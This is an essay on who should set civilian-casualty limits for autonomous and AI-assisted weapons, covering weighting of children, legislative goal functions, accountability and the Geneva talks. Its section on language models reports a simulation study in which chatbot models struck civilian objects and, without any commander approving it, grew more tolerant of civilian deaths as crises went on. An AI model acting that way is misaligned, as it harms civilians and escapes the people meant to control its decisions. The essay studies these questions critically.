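Part of their case is that killing children causes a stronger backlash, which harms the attacker. That is a reason to lower the strike's score for military advantage, and a designer who also raised the weight of each child because of the backlash would count it twice. The argument from vulnerability avoids this double counting, but it doesn't determine whether the weight should be 2 or 5.

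Giving children extra weight doesn't reduce the protection of adults as long as the limit stays the same. But an army that finds too many strikes blocked might raise the limit from 20 to 35 to compensate. The new limit would again allow the strike on the birthday party, even with children weighted at 5, and would also allow a strike on a house with 35 adults in it.

### Values that nobody entered into a language model

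All these proposals at least give a number that people can dispute. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can recommend strikes even if nobody has set a casualty limit or specified how much harm to a child should count. Their tendencies come from the text they learned from and how developers trained them afterwards.

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) measured these tendencies in 90 simulated crises set in three regions. OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1, none of which had special military training, played the countries in the conflict and chose actions over many turns. Drinkall recorded how often the models attacked civilian objects, and he gave their strikes a simulated casualty value modelled on the American cut-off.

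| Model | Civilian strikes per simulation | Average casualty value |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 3.47 | 28.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 0.90 | 17.6 |

All three models attacked civilian objects, with violation rates of 16.7% to 66.7%. This is worse than misjudging proportionality, because the law forbids such attacks whatever the military advantage. The models also became more tolerant of civilian harm as a crisis went on, without any commander approving the change. Their average casualty value rose by about two-thirds, from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

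An army that chose Llama 3.1 over Gemini 2.5 because it was cheaper or easier to run would also have chosen a system whose strikes had a casualty value about 60% higher. Drinkall says that selecting a model means choosing how much legal and moral risk to accept. The people selecting the model may not know they are making that choice, since the casualty value isn't a setting in the software.

The casualty value does not measure proportionality, because it leaves out military advantage. A model that picked a few very important targets near homes could score worse than one that bombed worthless targets in thinly populated areas. The value is also an average, so Llama 3.1's 28.4 does not mean that the model would have refused a strike expected to kill 40 people. Drinkall doesn't claim to predict how systems adapted for military use would behave. This limitation may matter in practice, because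 Scale AI built a military planning assistant, Defense Llama, by further training Meta's Llama 3, and that training could have made the model either more careful or less careful.

Knowing the legal rule doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions drawn from American military rules on the law of war, the use of force and professional ethics. Average accuracy ranged from about 81% to 95%. The models did worse on questions about moral reasoning and the treatment of prisoners than on more clear-cut rules.

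One question describes a target whose destruction would bring a significant advantage and probably cause 15 civilian casualties. The correct answer is that the attack may proceed only if the harm is not excessive and the unit takes feasible precautions. A model can get full marks without deciding whether 15 casualties is excessive. The academics and officers in Statman's experiment would probably have done well on this question too, even though the numbers of civilian deaths they accepted differed by hundreds.

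GPT-4o tied for the highest score in Johns and colleagues' test, at 95.4%, yet it was one of the three models that attacked civilian objects in Drinkall's simulations. The studies may have used different versions of it, and developers have since released much more capable models, so neither result shows how a current system would behave. But an army that tested a new model only with questions like those in Johns and colleagues' test could approve it without finding out how many civilians the model would accept killing to destroy an air base.

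## Who should set the values

Experts disagree so widely about how many civilian deaths are excessive that a designer can't simply look up a limit. Engineers usually leave the choice to commanders and governments, partly because no measurement could determine the right limit.

The law also gives this judgement to people other than the programmer. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a study the ICRC commissioned from the researcher Arthur Holland Michel, opens with the ICRC's own observations. In them, the ICRC repeats its view that the duties fall on those who "plan, decide on, and carry out military operations". A programmer who finished the software two years before the war usually isn't one of them.

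States' policies differ too, so Kwik and colleagues left political and ethical factors out of their model. A company that sells the same targeting software to two armies can't build in one army's limit without imposing it on the other.

### Choices that stay in the software

Engineers who leave the limit blank still make value judgements. Elands, Huizing and colleagues, of the Dutch research organisation TNO, pointed out in 2019 that armies had already automated some collateral damage estimation. The designers of those algorithms had decided which information mattered, what to merge into a single figure, what to ignore as noise and how to treat uncertainty. Such decisions can sway a commander who doesn't know anybody made them.

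Suppose a minister sets a limit of five expected deaths and leaves the rest to the engineers. A bomb aimed at a tank has a 90% chance of killing 2 civilians and a 10% chance of bringing down a house and killing 22. It will also break a water main, which will probably cause 3 more deaths from illness. With these invented figures, the verdict depends on how the engineers count:

| Method of counting | Deaths counted | Verdict at a limit of 5 |
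|---|---|---|
| Average of the two outcomes | 4 | Permitted |
| Average, ignoring outcomes with less than a 15% chance | 1.8 | Permitted |
| Worst case | 22 | Forbidden |
| Average, plus the later deaths from illness | 7 | Forbidden |

Elands and colleagues mention two available methods, averaging and planning for the worst case. Either could be reasonable, but a minister who hasn't heard how they differ doesn't know what a limit of five will allow.

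If the entry screen has a box for deaths but none for destroyed homes, commanders cannot give homes any weight. Default values are another risk. Arkin and colleagues clearly labelled their table as hypothetical, but a busy headquarters might keep whatever numbers came with the software. A supplier could prevent this by leaving the value blank and blocking the system from firing until a named person enters one.

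Engineers should at least run the four calculations above and show the minister the results, neither of which requires them to decide what a life is worth.

### Engineers and suppliers

Engineers' one real qualification for choosing the limit themselves is that they know what the software will do with it. A minister might not realise that raising every target's military advantage score by the same amount can turn a forbidden strike into a permitted one. A supplier can also refuse to sell a weapon without safeguards. If no other firm has a system as good, the supplier's refusal could protect civilians sooner than a treaty would.

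But a company answers to its owners and customers, and citizens can't vote it out. Engineers generally don't have to explain such choices to any public body, and professional codes of conduct are a weak substitute. A firm powerful enough to insist on a limit of two civilian deaths could also agree to a limit of twenty to win a contract.

A supplier's refusal to allow its software in autonomous weapons doesn't settle how many civilian deaths the army should accept in the strikes it plans by other means.

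### Commanders in the field

A commander near the fighting may know which road the offensive will take, or that a tank's crew has just run away. Nobody in the capital is likely to know either in time. Under the reasonable commander standard, weighing military advantage against civilian harm is also the commander's own judgement.

But commanders have soldiers to bring home, which adds to the bias towards their own troops that Zając mentions. The American captain who fired at a building with a mother and child inside had two wounded men with him. Many people would also have favoured their own soldiers, which is a good reason not to let anyone set a general exchange rate between soldiers and civilians at such a moment. If that captain had been setting the rate for an autonomous weapon, his fear for two men would have affected every later strike in the sector.

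Elands and colleagues also worry that orders from the political level often need interpretation by officers lower down, sometimes under great time pressure, and that soldiers can feel uncertain or uncomfortable about making ethical decisions. They conclude that such decisions belong to the legislature. But discomfort alone doesn't show that soldiers decide badly, and Dorsey would say it helps them decide carefully.

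### Ministers and heads of government

Ministers can see the whole campaign, and they have to defend it to allies, parliaments and voters. Some governments already set casualty limits through rules of engagement, as the United States has done.

The just war tradition reserves the decision to start a war for a proper authority, such as a legitimate government. In *The Automation of Authority*, Phillips (2021) doubts that an autonomous weapon starting hostilities with no human involved could meet this requirement. One could extend the argument to say that a government should also set casualty limits, since a decision about how many foreign civilians a country is prepared to kill is made in that country's name. The argument is weaker for casualty limits, because commanders have always made proportionality judgements without first consulting a minister.

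Politicians are further from the danger than commanders, but they have biases of their own. They answer to voters, who include soldiers' families but not the foreign civilians at risk. After an attack at home, voters may reward a leader who hits back hard. In an unpopular war, a leader may tighten the limit on expected civilian deaths to avoid bad headlines, even if this puts soldiers at greater risk. The American limit fell between the invasion of Iraq and the later war in Afghanistan, and reportedly rose again in the campaign against the Islamic State. Strategy explains part of these changes, which did not reflect any change in the value of a civilian's life.

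Requiring both a minister and a commander to approve the limit wouldn't reliably cancel out their biases, because both may put their own soldiers first. Phillips may be too optimistic in expecting oversight in large, stable democracies to prevent most abuses of autonomous weapons. The Pentagon cut most of its civilian protection staff within months, and Russia is among the leading developers of AI weapons.

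### Parliaments and the Dutch proposal

*Telling autonomous systems what to do* (Werkhoven, Kester and Neerincx, 2018) proposes a way for a legislature to set the values. It argues that an autonomous machine might meet far too many situations for anyone to write a procedure for each, so people should instead give it a goal function. This is a formula that assigns a value to every possible outcome of the machine's actions and includes moral values as well as practical aims.

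Elands and colleagues, including Kester, applied the idea to weapons and said who should write each part. They illustrate it with a self-driving car whose goal function gives separate weights to travel time, comfort, road safety and the environment. The car picks the route with the best total, so heavy traffic can change the route even if the weights stay the same.

For a weapon, the legislature writes the ethical part, which includes the law of war and, if possible, applies to every kind of operation. When the government approves a mission, it and the military authorities add strategic goals and rules of engagement. The commander then writes the mission's goal function, which must comply with all of this. The machine calculates the best course of action and explains it to the commander, who can approve or veto it. Engineers build and test the machine so that it follows the function and can't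 alter it. Courts decide who is to blame if something goes wrong.

Having legislators set the values in a separate goal function would take that decision away from programmers. Elands and colleagues say that manufacturers usually write a machine's objectives into its problem-solving code, where they are hard to see and update. Legislators can change a separate goal function by vote without rebuilding the machine. They could also debate it before a war, when they are not under attack.

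If the legislature sets the penalty for civilian deaths but the commander sets the military scores, the commander could undo the legislature's choice by raising those scores. Suppose the legislature sets the penalty at 5 points per expected civilian death, and the commander scores a truck at 8. A strike on the truck that is expected to kill two civilians scores −2, so the machine does not recommend it. If the commander doubles all the military scores, the same strike scores 6 and the machine recommends it, even though the legislature's penalty is still 5.

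To prevent this, parliament could approve a set of reference cases, such as "a truck behind the lines does not justify two deaths", and require every mission's goal function to give the same answers. It could also set a maximum number of deaths per strike that applies however the commander scores targets.

The proposal's treatment of vetoes is a more serious weakness. Anybody who intervenes against the machine's plan is accountable for disregarding the limits set by the legislature and military authorities, and may have to justify the decision to the judicial authorities. A commander who sees children walk into the target area might hesitate to stop the strike, even if the law requires stopping it. It would be safer to require commanders to justify firing against the machine's advice, but not holding fire.

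Elands and colleagues also see the scheme as a way to relieve commanders of moral pressure, which they think can lead to over-cautious decisions. But in a strike near homes, what they call over-caution may save a family.

A legislature represents its own voters. If the American public favours American soldiers over foreign civilians, as surveys suggest, an American legislature will probably do the same. Legislative debate might expose that preference, but foreign civilians would still have no vote.

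### What the procedure would need

Few legislators could judge whether 5 points per death is too low, but most could say whether they would accept the strikes that this value permits. Before a vote, engineers would therefore have to run the proposed goal function through many realistic cases and report whether it permits each strike, including cases where small changes in the method reverse the result.

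Elands and colleagues planned "choice model experiments", in which people choose between options and researchers infer how much each feature matters to them. These could show which trade-offs people make, but the disagreement among officers and academics suggests that no single set of weights would fit them all, so a legislature would still have to vote on the weights.

The procedure would also need an emergency rule. If no ethical goal function exists when a mission begins, Elands and colleagues would let the commander write one under time pressure and have the legislature evaluate it afterwards. Without a deadline for that evaluation, the commander's version could easily stay in force for the whole war.

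Finally, the values would need regular review. *A Socio-Technical Feedback Loop for Responsible Military AI Life-Cycles* (Heijnen, Schoonderwoerd et al., 2024), a later paper from the TNO group, describes four linked review cycles covering governance, design, development and operation. The people who make the rules are supposed to revise them in light of experience from operations. Developers also need a way to report that a rule is technically impossible to follow. Goal functions are now only one option, alongside fixed rules and learning from data that people have selected.

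Nothing described so far is the full procedure. American rules of engagement come closest, because senior officials approve a number and subordinates apply it, but the number comes from the executive and usually stays secret. Heijnen and colleagues say that committees and debates on military AI already exist, but that many are one-time exercises that respond to particular systems only when an event draws attention to them. Elands and colleagues acknowledged in 2019 that the claimed benefits of their framework still needed validation, and they invited military and government experts to help.

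### Courts and treaties

A court can hear from both the army and the victims, and its judges don't have to win the next election. The Israeli Supreme Court's ruling on targeted killing shows that judges can demand better intelligence before an attack. But judges normally can't act until somebody brings a case, and past convictions give them little guidance on where to set a limit.

A treaty could bind both sides in advance, so that neither would gain an advantage by loosening its limit. But states would find it very hard to agree on a number, because those that expect to bomb cities would insist on a high one. An army could then claim that the treaty permitted every strike below that number. States might find it easier to agree on a procedure, such as requiring each government to name the person who sets its limits and to record every change.

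### The people who would be killed

The civilians near the target have the most to lose, and they are the only candidates who don't share the attacker's bias. In ordinary life we usually think that people should have some say in risks that others impose on them for their own purposes, but these civilians have none.

Nobody can hold a free vote among the civilians at risk during a war, especially if the enemy controls their town. Many would presumably set the limit on civilian harm at zero, even for a country defending itself against invasion. Others might accept some risk if the attack could free them from an occupying army. An average of these answers would be no more authoritative than an average of the officers' answers in Statman's experiment.

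Residents could still influence the choice indirectly. An official could have the job of arguing for them whenever a government sets a limit, and the right to see the same intelligence as the generals. Residents can also help correct an army's count of the dead, as Khan and Gopal's work in Iraq suggests.

The most promising arrangement would share the decision among several candidates. Before any war, a legislature would set a limit on acceptable civilian harm, after hearing from someone representing foreign civilians. Ministers could lower the limit for a campaign, and commanders could lower it further in particular situations, such as when a street is full of refugees, but neither could raise it alone. A preference for one's own troops mostly pushes the limit up, so making it harder to raise than to lower would restrain that bias.

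With a ceiling on civilian harm, some soldiers may die because a commander had to let a target go. A government facing defeat would press hard for an exception, and the legislature should decide in advance how long one could last. Commanders would also need instructions to judge each strike that falls below the ceiling, or they might assume that all such strikes are allowed.

### Whether to publish the limits

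Elands and colleagues want each nation to publish its ethical goal function so that campaign groups, allies, judges and the public can inspect it. Otherwise, a voter who finds twenty civilian deaths per junior militant monstrous may learn of the figure only from a journalist, a year after the strikes.

The main objection, as with Zając's price tags, is that an enemy who knew the limit could shield its targets with civilians. The danger is greatest with a weapon that automatically holds fire above its limit. The American cut-off gives the enemy less to exploit, because a senior official can still approve an attack above it. Keeping the limit secret offers only partial protection, because an enemy that loses its isolated tanks but keeps the ones parked beside crowded buildings can work out roughly where the limit is.

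A government could publish the legislature's penalty for each civilian death and keep the commander's score for each target secret. The enemy then couldn't tell how many civilians would protect a tank. At a penalty of 5 points per death, two would be enough if the tank's score were 8, but it would take nine if the score were 40. The secrecy would also prevent voters from knowing how many civilians their army was prepared to kill to destroy a tank.

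Governments have another motive for secrecy, since a high limit would embarrass them. An outsider can't easily tell whether a government is hiding a figure to protect civilians or to protect a minister.

For these reasons, publishing everything while the fighting continues would probably be a mistake, but the government has little excuse for total secrecy. A committee of legislators with security clearance could see the current limits. The government could publish who sets them, how the estimates work and how often someone approved a strike above the limit. The United States has already published editions of its estimation method.

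After a campaign, the government could release the limits together with the expected and actual deaths for each strike. This would be of some use to a future enemy, who might expect similar limits in the next war. It would also let the public check for the first time whether deaths had stayed within the limits.

### Who answers for a wrongful death

Heijnen and colleagues describe an imaginary army base in a city that suicide bombers have attacked for months with explosives hidden in ordinary cars. The military organisation decides to use rapid-fire guns that can stop a car, the base commander authorises their installation, and a guard at the gate gives the order to fire. The guns may hit bystanders, and the guard may mistake a family's car for a car bomb. If the guns kill a family, the organisation, the commander and the guard have all contributed, and each can blame the others.

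An autonomous weapon with a preset limit divides the decision among more people. Suppose a minister sets a limit of three civilian deaths per tank, a general approves the weapon for service, and a lieutenant launches it. The weapon destroys a tank and kills ten people in the house next door.

If tests had shown that the weapon often failed to detect people indoors, and the general approved it anyway, the general should answer for the deaths. If the supplier hid those test results, the supplier is to blame instead. If the lieutenant had watched refugees enter the house and launched without telling anyone, she is responsible, even though other people set the limit and provided the weapon. If the weapon counted correctly and attacked because the count was within the minister's limit of ten, the minister should have to justify that limit. The lieutenant still couldn't use it as an excuse if she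 could see that the attack was plainly excessive.

It's harder to say who should answer for the harm if everybody behaved fairly reasonably. Suppose the general knew the weapon sometimes miscounted but thought the error rate was acceptable, the minister assumed the general had allowed for errors, and the lieutenant trusted them both. Elands and colleagues call this the "many hands problem" and say it already exists in ordinary military operations, where so many people and programs contribute that hardly anyone understands the whole process. A criminal court might convict nobody, because none of the three knew the harm would be clearly excessive.

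Researchers call the result an accountability gap. Verdiesen's doctoral thesis, *Comprehensive Human Oversight over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2024), which the Royal Netherlands Army supported, argues that human control over the weapon won't be enough to solve such problems, partly because nobody can intervene after launch. She proposes adding oversight by institutions. People would have to explain their past decisions to a body that can hold them to account, which would also let others learn from their mistakes.

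A common test of human control, which Heijnen and colleagues take from the philosophers Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven, requires that an outcome be traceable to at least one person in the chain of design and operation. Tracing a death to a gate guard who had a few seconds to decide would be enough to pass. A fairer test would also require that the person had the authority, information and time to prevent the death.

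An army could assign much of the responsibility before launching a weapon. Whoever sets a limit would sign for it, whoever approves the weapon would sign for its measured error rate, and whoever launches it would sign for the judgement that conditions still match the ones assumed. Investigators would then know whom to question first. If a strike harms a family in their house, the state should compensate them without waiting for the investigation to finish, since the ICRC holds that the parties to a conflict remain responsible for the effects of their weapons, whatever machine they used.

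### The Red Cross position and the talks in Geneva

The ICRC holds that humans must decide whether the expected harm is excessive, and that they can't transfer responsibility for this to a machine or computer program. They may use software to help, including to estimate collateral damage. But the ICRC warns that a person who only approves or rejects a finished recommendation can become a "rubber stamp". It wants users to be able to understand and challenge the output, check it against another source and take enough time to think.

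On this view, a commander must make the legal judgement herself, even when a legislature has set a limit she can't exceed. If parliament allows up to three deaths per tank, a commander who expects two must still decide whether two would be excessive. Zając could reply that humans do make the judgement under his scheme, a few days in advance. The ICRC's wording counts against this reply, because it refers to the harm and advantage expected from "an attack", and his commanders judge a whole class of attacks.

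States have spent more than a decade discussing lethal autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN-backed treaty that restricts particularly harmful weapons. The draft *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (CCW GGE on LAWS, 2025) would allow armies to use them only in accordance with the law of war, including proportionality. It also refers to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The proportionality clause repeats the existing duty and doesn't specify who should set a casualty limit.

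In August 2026 the ICRC called the latest draft a sufficient basis for negotiating a binding treaty. The group of government experts adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, according to a UN transcript of its chair's later remarks to delegates. The report sets out elements of a possible agreement without deciding whether that agreement would be binding. States still disagreed about the effect of the wording. In another UN transcript, Turkey's delegate said that the references to human judgement and control create no new legal standard and don't require constant direct control over a weapon.

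The treaty's 128 member states then met in Geneva in November. About 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. Any one state could block a decision, according to *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report carried by WFTV. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed starting negotiations, but the meeting did not adopt their proposal.

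On 21 November the states agreed to spend the next two years on the "elaboration of an international instrument". Some governments had objected to the word "negotiate", the conference president told AFP (*Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026). He said the work should establish which weapons the law of war already forbids and which states could regulate. The work may produce a binding treaty or something weaker. Reuters reports that some observers and former officers want states to consider a separate process that doesn't need everyone's consent. In the meantime, each government can decide for itself who sets its casualty limits and whether to tell the public.
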